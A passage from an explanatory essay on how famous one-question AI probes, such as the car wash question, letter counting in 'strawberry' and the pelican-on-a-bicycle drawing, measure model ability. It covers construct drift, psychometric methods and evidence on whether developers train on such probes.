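More runs give a better estimate of P, and so of the whole right-hand side, but they can't separate the effect of ability from that of the quirk. If a is close to zero, nearly all the differences between models come from quirks, such as GPT-OSS-120B's weak preference for walking. Asking many different questions reduces the influence of quirks, because a model's quirks partly cancel out across them.

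*The Carwash Test*, which sets out the method behind the chat-app runs, acknowledges that the question "is not a measure of capability". The stated aim is to test whether a model keeps track of what a question is about when its surface details are misleading. That is worth testing, but a single question is a narrow test even of that.

### A gap in common sense or a trick?

According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took the failures as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, while others blamed the people asking the question for leaving out information.

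The second view has some merit. People normally ask whether to walk or drive only when both would work, so the question implies that walking is an option. It also doesn't specify where the car is. More than a quarter of Rapidata's respondents said walk, although some may have tapped a button without thinking.

By contrast, *The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, argues that the question is clear in ordinary conversation, because a listener should assume that the car is with the user and runs unless told otherwise. Jo's experiment supports this view more than the other one. In one version, Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home with the car parked in the driveway, which removes most of the ambiguity, but the model still answered correctly only six times out of 20. The explanations in Opper's June poll also support this view, since models that recommended walking wrote about fuel, engine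 wear and exercise, and hardly ever suggested that the car might already be at the car wash.

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that the gap is real. They built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. Each pair differs by a tiny edit that reverses the right answer, such as changing a couch to a lamp when the choice depends on whether someone can carry it. Five people judged every version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the answer to each. (The car wash scenario appears to be among the candidates that failed this process even after a rewrite, though not necessarily because people disagreed about the answer.)

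Ten models were tested in July 2026. They chose correctly 73% of the time when an object had to be at the destination, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of hidden requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Accuracy on the questions that required an object at the destination varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%.

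The paired versions also revealed the opposite mistake. When the requirement did not apply, the models still acted as if it did in 12% to 39% of cases, compared with 10% for people. This is like telling someone to drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. Opus 4.6 got every scenario right when the requirement applied but ranked fourth across both versions. Anyone with a favourite trick question can use the same method by also asking a version in which the obvious answer is right.

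### Many trick questions together

A large set of such questions may track model strength better than a single question does. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate an answer. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, refusing with a sound explanation 55% of the time, followed by GPT-5.5 at 46%, while MiniMax-M2.7 came last at 9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that success closely tracks general reasoning ability.

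They also fitted an item response model, and its ability estimates ranked the models much as their plain scores did. This adds little, because their version of the model assumes that every question discriminates equally. When all the models answer all the questions, that assumption guarantees the same order. The assumption also prevents the analysis from identifying questions that discriminate weakly or negatively.

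For four models, Wu and colleagues went back to the failures in which the model had noticed the problem but complied anyway. When they asked about the underlying fact alone, more than 90% of the answers were right. They take this as evidence that the models had the common sense but did not apply it. That fits the car wash results, in which rewording the question often produced the right answer. However, the models had already shown in these cases that they knew about the problem, so the result is weaker evidence about failures in which they never mentioned it.

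Even large test sets can rank models differently. Four models took both this test and CORE-100, and their rankings on the two have a correlation of −0.8. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first of the ten models on CORE-100 and tenth of the 12 on this test. With only four models in common, a random ranking would give a correlation this low one time in six, so this may be chance. But the tests also involve different tasks. In CORE-100, a model picks one of two options, while in this test it has to refuse a request that looks reasonable. Wu and colleagues also selected requests that a strong model had failed, which may have made the test unusually hard for similar models.

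### Models from later in 2026

Nearly three quarters of the models in the June poll still failed the car wash question. This suggests that Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, was wrong to say it would no longer fool models because "it's been learned". The models that passed included Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-5.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed.

The poll is also hard to reconcile with the July results. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 all recommended walking in the poll, but each scored at least 96% on CORE-100's questions about objects that had to be at the destination. The poll's format, or how much the models reasoned before voting, probably mattered more than any lack of common sense.

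Nobody appears to have published a careful test of the question on GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out that autumn. If they answer "drive", that is weak evidence of better common sense, because the question and its answer had been circulating widely online for months by then.

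## When does an unchanged question start to measure something else?

The car wash question was probably never a good guide to model strength. Other questions start out as reasonable tests of a skill and later stop being so. This is construct drift, a change over time in what an unchanged question measures. It differs from a ceiling effect, in which a question still measures the original skill but is too easy to separate the models. After construct drift, a question may separate them clearly, but by something else, such as whether they have seen the answer before.

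### Three ideas from educational testing

Exam boards reuse questions for years, so they have to check whether old questions still work as they used to. Item parameter drift is a change over time in a question's difficulty or discrimination. Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger (1988), in *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift*, studied ten years of results from an American physics exam. They found that questions had steadily become easier or harder depending on their topic, and attributed this to changes in which parts of physics schools emphasised. They found no evidence that discrimination had changed.

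Han and Guo (2011), in *Potential Impact of Item Parameter Drift Due to Practice and Curriculum Change*, add practice and security breaches to the causes of drift. A famous AI probe has almost no security, because the question has been widely published.

In a well-run exam, few questions drift. NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift Study* (2021) flagged between 4.2% and 6.9% of the questions in a large school test for drift, depending on the subject, and the overall scale stayed stable. An exam with many questions can still be reliable when a few of them drift, but drift in a one-question probe affects the whole result.

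Differential item functioning means that a question is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. The groups must be equal in ability because a group that is better at the whole subject should do better on a fair question too. *Multilevel Modeling of Item Parameter Drift*, which credits the idea to Goldstein (1983), treats item parameter drift as differential item functioning between groups who took a test at different times. For AI, the groups could be models from different developers or generations.

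Measurement invariance is the absence of such differences. For a test-taker with ability θ in group g,

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \theta, g) = P(\text{pass} \mid \theta)$$

If someone already knows a test-taker's ability, learning the test-taker's group should not change the predicted result. When this holds for a whole test, higher scores mean higher ability; otherwise, scores can rise or fall for other reasons.

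Statistics can show that a question works differently from before, but not whether it measures something new. The American physics questions, for example, changed in difficulty but still tested physics. Construct drift has occurred when the original skill no longer explains who passes and who fails. Checking for this usually requires looking at how test-takers reach their answers.

### IQ tests across generations

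Average scores on IQ tests rose for much of the 20th century, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. The rise shows that people became more intelligent only if the tests measured the same abilities in the same way in each generation, a property called measurement invariance. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues examined five tests, including one taken by Dutch adults in 1967 and 1999, and concluded that invariance between generations was "untenable". Some parts of the tests, but not all, were biased between generations, so the gains did not simply reflect increases in the abilities the tests were meant to measure.

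The closest human parallel to an unchanged probe comes from Norway, whose armed forces have given young men the same test every year since 1954. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) found that the rise in scores up to 1993 came mainly from puzzles with figures, and the later fall mainly from word comprehension and arithmetic. Neither trend reflected a uniform change in general ability, and the researchers warn against comparing scores over long periods without allowing for changes in how the test works.

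In 2015, two researchers reported that intelligence in France was falling and argued that the cause was biological. They based this on a recent sample that had done worse than the original sample on a test whose scoring dated from 1999. *No negative Flynn effect in France* (Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon, 2021) found that scores had fallen only on the parts that depend on cultural knowledge. In those parts, about a quarter of the questions were significantly harder for the recent sample than for people of equal ability in the original one. Some facts that most adults knew in 1999 may have become obscure, which would make questions about them harder even if intelligence had not changed.

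Famous AI probes usually get easier as their answers become more widely available. This can happen within months, since a new model may be trained on what people wrote about the previous model's mistakes.

### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose a question has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1. A weak model has an ability of 0 and passes 18% of the time, while a stronger model has an ability of 1.5 and passes 68% of the time. The weak model's developer then trains it on this question, which lowers the question's difficulty for that model from 1 to −1.

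| | Weak model (θ = 0) | Stronger model (θ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the question | 18% | 68% |
| Only the weak model trained | 82% | 68% |
| Both models trained | 82% | 98% |

The ranking reverses although neither model's ability has changed. The weak model still passes only 18% of the time on an equally hard question for which it had no such training. Someone who assumed the famous question still had a difficulty of 1 would conclude from the 82% pass rate that the weak model's ability was 2, half a unit above the stronger model's.

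If a tester runs each model once and only one passes, that model is the stronger one 90% of the time before the training and 32% of the time after it.

If both developers train on the question, it ranks the models correctly again, but both now score closer to the maximum. A single run of each model would give the same result 80% of the time, up from 39% before any training. Drift therefore makes a question less able to distinguish models when it affects them all equally, and can make it misleading when it affects only some of them. Qwen's win over Claude Opus 4.7 at drawing pelicans looks like a reversal of this kind, but we can't tell from the drawings whether training caused it.

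The example assumes that training makes the question easier without changing its discrimination. Memorising the answer would damage the measurement more, because the pass rate among models that had memorised it would no longer depend on ability.

### From counting letters to remembering the answer

A model has to work out how an unfamiliar word is spelled before it can count the r's in it. For "strawberry", it could instead repeat the answer from one of the many web pages about how many r's that word has.

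Letter counting was never a clean test of counting. *CharBench* (2025) found that models' accuracy was linked more strongly to how often the letter occurred in the word than to how software had split the word into pieces, the usual explanation for their mistakes. That link could arise partly because some models tend to give the same answer whatever the word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, which did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the same number most of the time, typically one, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. A model that always answers "one" is right about every word with a single r and wrong about "strawberry", so its score depends on which words the tester chooses.

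A model may score above chance without counting, because a word's length gives some clue to how many times a letter is likely to appear in it. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) therefore includes versions of its counting tasks with examples chosen so that such clues don't help. People who ask models to count the letters in words like "strawberry" rarely take this precaution.

By November 2025, the leading models could answer the plain "strawberry" question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that slight variations still caused errors. Gemini failed when the question misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and included a parenthesis, and another example asked about a made-up word. The failures "were not hard to find", but they were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the models failed.

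In April 2026, GPT-5.5 was right about "strawberry" and wrong about "cranberry", which fits the same pattern. But each result comes from a single run, and a model that was right 80% of the time on both words would produce this split 16% of the time by chance.

A better test would ask the question many times about "strawberry" and about other ordinary words with three r's. A model that counts the letters should do about equally well on all of them, while one that has memorized the answer should do much better on "strawberry". Misspelled and invented words are less useful here because a model may find their spelling harder to work out. A gap would not show that a developer deliberately trained the model on the question, since the model could have learned the answer from ordinary web pages.

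### Tools and thinking time

A model that can run code doesn't have to count letters itself. One line of Python, `"strawberry".count("r")`, gives the answer, and the same line works for "cranberry" or an invented word. Changing the word can therefore reveal that a model memorized the answer, but not that it used a tool. The question now measures whether the model has the tool, uses it and copies the word correctly, so a weak model that runs code could easily beat a much stronger one that doesn't.

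Whether a model uses tools doesn't matter to someone who just wants letters counted, but anyone comparing the strength of two models should give both the same tools or none.

Reasoning effort causes a similar problem, as it did with the car wash question. In early 2023, people usually had to ask a model in the prompt to work through a problem. By 2026, many models had a setting for reasoning effort. If a company changes the default between two releases, people who try the same question on both may see an improvement or decline caused entirely by the setting.

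*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives a more systematic example. It measures changes in how models tend to behave after release, and reports that a few hundred tokens of reasoning, often unfinished, hid most of the change. It recommends testing models with reasoning both on and off, since users often shorten it or turn it off to save time and money. The experiments tested behaviour rather than ability, and it is not yet known whether reasoning hides as much in larger models.

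### The 2023 dispute over prime numbers

In the months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, many users became convinced it was getting worse. That summer, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to prove them right in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions, such as whether 17077 is prime, and told both to think step by step. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy on 500 numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

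The second figure is suspicious because guessing on a yes-or-no question should give about 50%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. When they also tried 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves, they found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only each model's usual guess had changed.

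They also looked at the March version's working. In one answer, the model listed the possible divisors of 19997 and correctly said that none divided it, but it did none of the divisions, so it had only imitated the method.

Their broader argument was that capability and behaviour are different. A model acquired its capabilities in an expensive first stage of training that companies did not repeat, while cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning changed how it responded. A model could therefore keep a capability and stop showing it in response to a particular prompt. (The division is less neat now, because developers also use later training to make models better at reasoning.)

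Chen and colleagues revised their paper in October 2023 and added 500 composite numbers, so readers can look at the results for primes and composites separately.

| Model version | Primes right | Composites right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

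These figures seem to contradict the reply, since GPT-4's March version recognised 70% of the composites instead of calling nearly all of them prime. The results probably differ because the two tests used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5 and are easy to spot. To rule out such shortcuts, Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes above 30.

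Someone who looked only at the last digit, and called a number prime unless that digit ruled it out, would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March, so GPT-4's score was poor evidence that it could test whether a number is prime. The matching score doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut. Telling it to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, so its working evidently helped, and Chen and colleagues found the logic mostly sound in the eight answers they inspected.

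By June, GPT-4 was ignoring the instruction to work step by step. Its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to four, the length of "[No]". Its score now depended mostly on which answer it gave when it skipped the working. GPT-3.5 had improved partly because it now reasoned before answering. In March, it had tended to answer "No" first and then reason its way to the opposite conclusion, and the scoring counted the first answer.

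On questions about prime numbers, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 34 points in March and trailed it by 25 in June. On medical licensing questions, GPT-4 led by 32 points in March and still led by 27 in June. Anyone who judged the models by the prime-number questions would have correctly picked GPT-4 as the stronger one in March, then wrongly picked GPT-3.5 in June.

Other tests in the paper also measured changes in style or willingness to answer. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the newer version added text around the code, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion survey questions in March and 23.4% in June, so by then a question about America's future importance mostly tested whether it would give an opinion.

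Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the paper did not show a loss of capability, but it did not rule one out either, because the June version hardly ever attempted the working. They also accepted that a change in behaviour could hurt users as much as a loss of capability, by breaking prompts and software that relied on the old behaviour.

Scores on unchanged tests have continued to move in both directions. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed several lines of open chat models on benchmarks of trustworthiness. From one generation to the next, scores changed by 8 points on average, compared with about 2 points in a simulation of chance variation, and nearly half of the changes were declines. Some of those models may have become less trustworthy, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether they did or whether the benchmarks began to measure something else.

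### Comparing models of equal strength

Comparing models that are equally strong overall can reveal drift. If a question measures strength, the models should be about equally likely to pass it, whoever made them and whenever they came out. A difference between developers or generations suggests that something else affects the result.

The standard calculation, the Mantel-Haenszel method, puts test-takers into bands of similar ability, compares the groups within each band and combines the results:

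$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

In band k, A and B are the numbers of one developer's models that pass and fail, C and D are the corresponding numbers for another developer, and N is the total number of models. A result of 1 means no difference between the developers. Suppose each developer has ten models in each band. In the weaker band, six of the first developer's models pass and two of the second's do. In the stronger band, nine and seven pass. The formula gives 3.75/0.75 = 5, so among equally strong models, the odds of passing are five times as high for the first developer's models as for the second's.

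In the earlier example, training multiplied the weak model's odds by about 20. Running the question about six times on that model and six times on an untrained one of equal ability would probably detect this, but it would show only that those two models differ. To show a difference between developers or generations, a tester needs several models from each.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have the same score on Epoch AI's index, but on the car wash question GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten and GPT-5.1 was never right. If the two models were equally good at the question, a gap that large would occur about once in 320 comparisons. Something other than overall strength must have differed between them, but the comparison doesn't show what.

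In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison. They used results from 81 models on HarmBench, a set of requests that models ought to refuse, and compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by overall tendency to refuse, then simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference to set a threshold that chance would rarely exceed. The difference between the two developers exceeded that threshold on 13 of the 398 requests.

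The researchers then divided the requests into direct ones, ones embedded in a longer scenario and ones for copyrighted text, and matched models separately on each kind. Only one request still stood out. The overall score had probably combined several tendencies, so models with the same total were not really alike. Reproducing copyrighted text, for instance, depends largely on what a model has memorised. However, the narrower scores came from the same requests the researchers were checking, so matching on them could also have hidden real differences between the developers. Models from the same company also share training methods, so 11 of them provide less evidence than 11 unrelated models would.

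Another comparison in the study shows why matching is necessary. Models available only through their developers' services passed 78% of the requests on average, while openly downloadable models passed 51%. But once models were matched on ability, no request showed an unusual difference between the two groups, so the gap in averages didn't show that any particular request was biased.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared results on the same questions in English and other languages. After adjustment for overall differences, an average of 48% of the questions in MGSM, a set of maths problems, and 32% of those in MMLU differed significantly in difficulty from the English versions. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. Swahili had the most questions that differed on MMLU, so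 a probe that works in English may be a rather different test in Swahili.

All these comparisons need a measure of strength that has not itself drifted. A single probe can't provide one, because if a tester matched models by their results on the probe, it would show no difference between them. An index built from many benchmarks is better because drift in one of them has little effect. But if a developer trained its models to do well on most public benchmarks, the index would overestimate their strength. The models would look unexpectedly weak on a probe they had not been trained for, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the probe had drifted.

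Leftover differences between models can also have more than one plausible explanation. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model that scores other models' answers during training, agreed with suspected wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the faulty questions in training, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to that kind of benchmark, but the results alone don't show which.

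### When models favour different questions

The usual two-parameter model can't describe a lasting reversal. It gives each model a single ability, and as long as discrimination is positive, the model with the higher ability must have the higher chance of passing every question. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a model that allows exceptions:

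$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert$$

Here θ is the model's overall performance and β is how easy the question is. The last term is the distance between the model's position z and the question's position w on a two-dimensional map. A model is more likely to pass the questions near it. The distance plays the same role as the quirk u in the car wash equation, except that neighbouring questions have similar quirks, so researchers can look for what those questions have in common.

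They applied this to 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The total scores of a small Phi model and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 questions one was right and the other wrong. Two models that each got a random 56% of the questions right would disagree on even more, about 2,800, so the differences between tasks are better evidence that these two models have different strengths. Phi got 92% of the questions on adjective order right and DeepSeek 56%, while on geometric shapes Phi got 22% and DeepSeek 56%.

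Many neighbouring questions had the same correct answer, as in the prime number dispute. In one set of 250 logic puzzles, a model called BgGPT was right on all 122 questions whose answer was "yes" and on none of the 128 whose answer was "no". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Both scored about 50%, but a tester who tried a single "yes" puzzle would have thought BgGPT was far better than Hebrew-Gemma.

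Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score came from which answers happened to be correct. Removing that part moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The corrected ranking may not be more accurate, however. In a separate experiment, 17 models chose between labelled options such as A and B. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from scoring the full text of the options, but a similar correction lowered the correlation to 0.88.

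## Do developers train on famous probes, and how could anyone tell?

A developer can make a famous question easier for its model by training on it, without making the model any stronger. Many people suspect developers of doing this with the pelican riding a bicycle. Castillo (2026) writes in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* that Willison's drawings are often among the most upvoted comments in discussions of new models on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Willison says that almost every time he shares one, somebody asks how he knows that developers aren't training for it.

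### The motive

A good drawing at launch is free advertising. A blogger at kuber.studio argues that companies would be foolish not to prepare for tests this famous, because the tests never change and the next release is always weeks away. That opinion doesn't show that any company has done it, but the companies certainly know about the pelican test.

In February 2026, Jeff Dean, who leads Google's Gemini work, promoted Gemini 3.1 Pro with a video that included an animated pelican on a bicycle. Willison's *161 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”* points out another pelican two minutes into OpenAI's September video about GPT-6 Astra. In November, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared a game built by Gemini 4 Carbon in which the player explores Google's campus as a pelican on a bicycle.

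None of this is evidence that developers train on famous probes, because a company can run a famous prompt on a finished model and publish the drawing only if it is good.

### Willison's reply

In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison argued mainly that a developer who trained a model for this test would get caught. If a model ever drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it to draw all sorts of other creatures and vehicles, and much worse drawings would reveal the training. He added that any such training was clearly going badly, since even the best models still drew awful pelicans.

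He also quoted a denial by Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI: "we do not hill climb on svg art". Hill climbing means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score on a particular test. The denial covers all SVG drawing, which is broader than it needed to be. But it is one employee's statement about one company, and it predates the 2026 models.

The argument that developers can't be training for the test because the pelicans are awful has not lasted. Willison repeated it in July 2026 in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, saying he would expect much better results if they were. Seven weeks later he tried GPT-6 Astra. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (2026) reports that its pelicans at every effort level were better than the best one from GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining argument is that a developer who trained for the test would get caught,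 and its strength depends on what the developer did.

### Four explanations for a better pelican

The first possibility is that developers train on famous probes by accident, since the vast numbers of web pages in their training data now include many pelicans on bicycles. In a Hacker News discussion in July 2026, Willison accepted this but doubted that companies had deliberately tuned their models for the task. Exposure can matter a lot for a question like the number of r's in "strawberry", because the answer is a single digit. A drawing is much harder to learn this way, and most of the published examples are bad. Willison thinks that if they had any effect, they would make a model's pelicans worse.

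A developer could instead train on the exact prompt, by having a model draw thousands of pelicans on bicycles and reinforcing the best attempts. The probe would then mostly measure that training (an extreme case of construct drift), and the model's other drawings would improve much less. Willison's check would expose this kind of cheating.

Training on the whole family of tasks is harder to detect. When Hacker News discussed Castillo's experiment, one commenter said that any competent researcher who wanted better pelicans would vary the animals and vehicles, since models learn more general skills that way. Drawings of an otter on a scooter would then improve too. The probe would still be a fair test of drawing, but a good pelican would no longer suggest that the model was also good at maths. This sort of training can work on fairly small models. Surya Narreddi used reinforcement learning,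 which strengthens whatever led to a model's better attempts, to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code that paints watercolour-style pictures.

Finally, the model may simply be better at most things. Willison observes in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (2026) that leading models from the second half of 2026 tend to be much better at visual reasoning and design than their predecessors. If general improvement explains this, the pelican test can keep tracking model strength until scores reach their ceiling.

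The table shows what each explanation predicts. Training on the family has two rows because "the family" could mean animals on vehicles or SVG drawing as a whole.

| Explanation | Pelican on a bicycle | Otter on a scooter | Other SVG drawings | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental exposure | Slight change, in either direction | Same | Same | Same |
| Training on the exact prompt | Much better | Little change | Little change | Same |
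| Training on animals on vehicles | Better | Better | Perhaps slightly better | Same |
| Training on SVG drawing | Better | Better | Better | Same |
| General improvement | Better | Better | Better | Better |

Real cases will be messier because a developer can do several of these at once. One commenter suspected that data suppliers were already selling companies good drawings of animals on vehicles as training data. Willison replied that if such a product existed, someone would probably have told him by now, despite any nondisclosure agreement. He is well known enough that not having heard of one is some evidence against it, but it is weak evidence about work inside a company.

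### Castillo's experiment

In July 2026, Dylan Castillo ran the check that Willison had threatened to run. Willison (2026) admitted that he had done only random spot checks, much less thorough than Castillo's.

Castillo combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). This gave 48 prompts, all worded almost exactly like Willison's. Seven models each drew every pair three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marked each drawing from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and how well the action made sense, and Castillo averaged the three marks.

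Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 pairs. Every model drew cats, whales and raccoons better than pelicans.

These rankings are weak evidence of whether developers train on the probe, because some things are harder to draw than others. A developer could train a model heavily on bicycle drawings and still not get bicycles to rank above skateboards. A bicycle needs two matching wheels, a frame that reaches both, handlebars, a seat and pedals, and the judge found one of these missing or disconnected in two thirds of the bicycle drawings.

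Castillo therefore used a regression to remove the difficulty of each pair. It treats a drawing's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \mu_m + d_{av} + p_m + b_m + c_m + \varepsilon$$

Here μ is how well model m draws in general, and d is how easy the pair of animal a and vehicle v is for all models. The next three terms are model m's own advantages: p applies only to pelicans, b only to bicycles, and c only to a pelican on a bicycle. The last term, ε, is the remaining variation.

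Suppose a model averages 3.8 for pelicans on other vehicles, 3.5 for other animals on bicycles and 4.0 for everything else. If the combination has no effect of its own, the model's pelicans on bicycles should average 3.8 + 3.5 − 4.0 = 3.3. If they average 3.9, the model is 0.6 points better at the famous prompt than expected from its other drawings. The regression then compares this 0.6-point difference with the average difference for all seven models, in case the combination is easier or harder than its parts for all models.

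Castillo estimated three effects for each of the seven models, 21 in all. The pelican effects ran from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to significant. The bicycle effects ran from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini's had a p-value of 0.022, meaning an estimate at least that large would turn up 2.2% of the time if the true effect were zero. None of the other 20 effects had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

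One significant result in 21 tests is about what chance would produce, since 21 × 0.05 = 1.05. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass by chance 66% of the time. The usual correction for running this many tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, and Gemini's result doesn't come close to meeting it. The result also doesn't look like the effect of training on the famous prompt, because it applies to every animal on a bicycle.

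GLM-5.2 had the largest advantage on the exact prompt, at +0.35 points (p = 0.12). Before doing any analysis, Castillo thought the model's first pelican on a bicycle looked slightly better than its other drawings, though the same batch contained a good heron on a skateboard. Two days earlier, Willison had written that GLM-5.2's pelicans outclassed those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although he doubted that the model itself was in Fable's class. In November, he noticed that the pelicans from GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 had lost the distinctive look of the earlier ones. That could mean the developer had changed its training data, but it doesn't show that the old data contained pelicans. Running Castillo's prompts on all three versions would show whether GLM-5.2 had an advantage that its successors lack.

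### Do the pictures look memorised?

Some people think the drawings are too much alike to be original. Willison noticed that the pelicans tend to ride from left to right on a red bicycle under a blue sky.

Castillo had another AI model record which way each animal faced and what else was in the scene. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other pair was unanimous. This could happen without training on the probe, because 81% of the drawings with bicycles and 78% of those with pelicans faced right, compared with 60% of all drawings. If those two tendencies add up on the log-odds scale, about 91% of pelicans on bicycles should face right, and all 21 would do so about one time in seven. A commenter on Hacker News plausibly suggested that bicycles tend to face right because the chain is on the right-hand side and people usually photograph them from that side.

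Other animal and vehicle pairs also had recurring details. Every drawing of a flamingo on a boat included a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves, although nobody suspects companies of training models to draw otters on planes.

### What the experiment could have missed

With only three drawings of each pair per model, the estimates are imprecise. Castillo gives the margin of error as about ±0.6 points on average and says that the test won't detect smaller boosts. This margin seems to apply to the exact prompt, since Gemini's p-value implies only about ±0.23 for its bicycle effect, which is estimated from many more pictures. Even a true boost of 0.6 on the exact prompt, a large improvement on a five-point scale, would reach significance only about half the time.

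Adding drawings of only the famous pair, a pelican on a bicycle, would shrink the margin of error to about ±0.35 if each model made 30 instead of three. The whole experiment cost roughly $80, or 8 cents a drawing, and the extra drawings would add around $15.

Even with a bigger sample, the regression could not detect a boost shared equally by all seven models, because it compares each model with their average. If all seven developers had trained on pelicans equally, the results would just make pelicans on bicycles look easy to draw. The only evidence against this is the raw ranking. Pelicans on bicycles placed 42nd out of 48, about where one would expect a hard animal on a hard vehicle, so there is no sign of a shared boost, though a modest one could be hidden.

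The AI judge is less of a worry. Luna comes from the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, but if it favoured Terra's style, it would raise Terra's marks for every pair, which would not change the three effects. Castillo did not check whether Luna gives the same drawing the same mark twice, but Luna's marks did reflect real faults. Many models took "plane" to mean a flat surface and drew the animal standing on one, and Luna gave 20% of the plane drawings a 1 or 2 for the vehicle, compared with none of the boat drawings.

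The choice of models matters more. Castillo tested neither the small Qwen model that beat Claude Opus 4.7 in April nor the Gemini Pro model whose pelican Google had advertised, and the experiment came too early to include GPT-6 Astra. The experiment is decent evidence that none of the seven models tested had a large individual advantage on one prompt. But it provides no evidence about training on SVG drawing in general, because that would raise a model's scores for all 48 pairs, and the regression would attribute the increase to general drawing ability.

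### What Google has said about SVG

People most often suspect Google of such general training. Willison, in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (2026), called that model's pelican the best he had seen so far. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Dean's video for that release also showed a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe driving a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle on a skateboard and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. Willison, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), connected this with his own promise to test other creatures on other vehicles. Google chose the examples, so they don't show typical drawings, but they make training on the exact prompt an unlikely explanation. By July, Willison thought there was a chance that Google had optimised Gemini for any animal on any vehicle.

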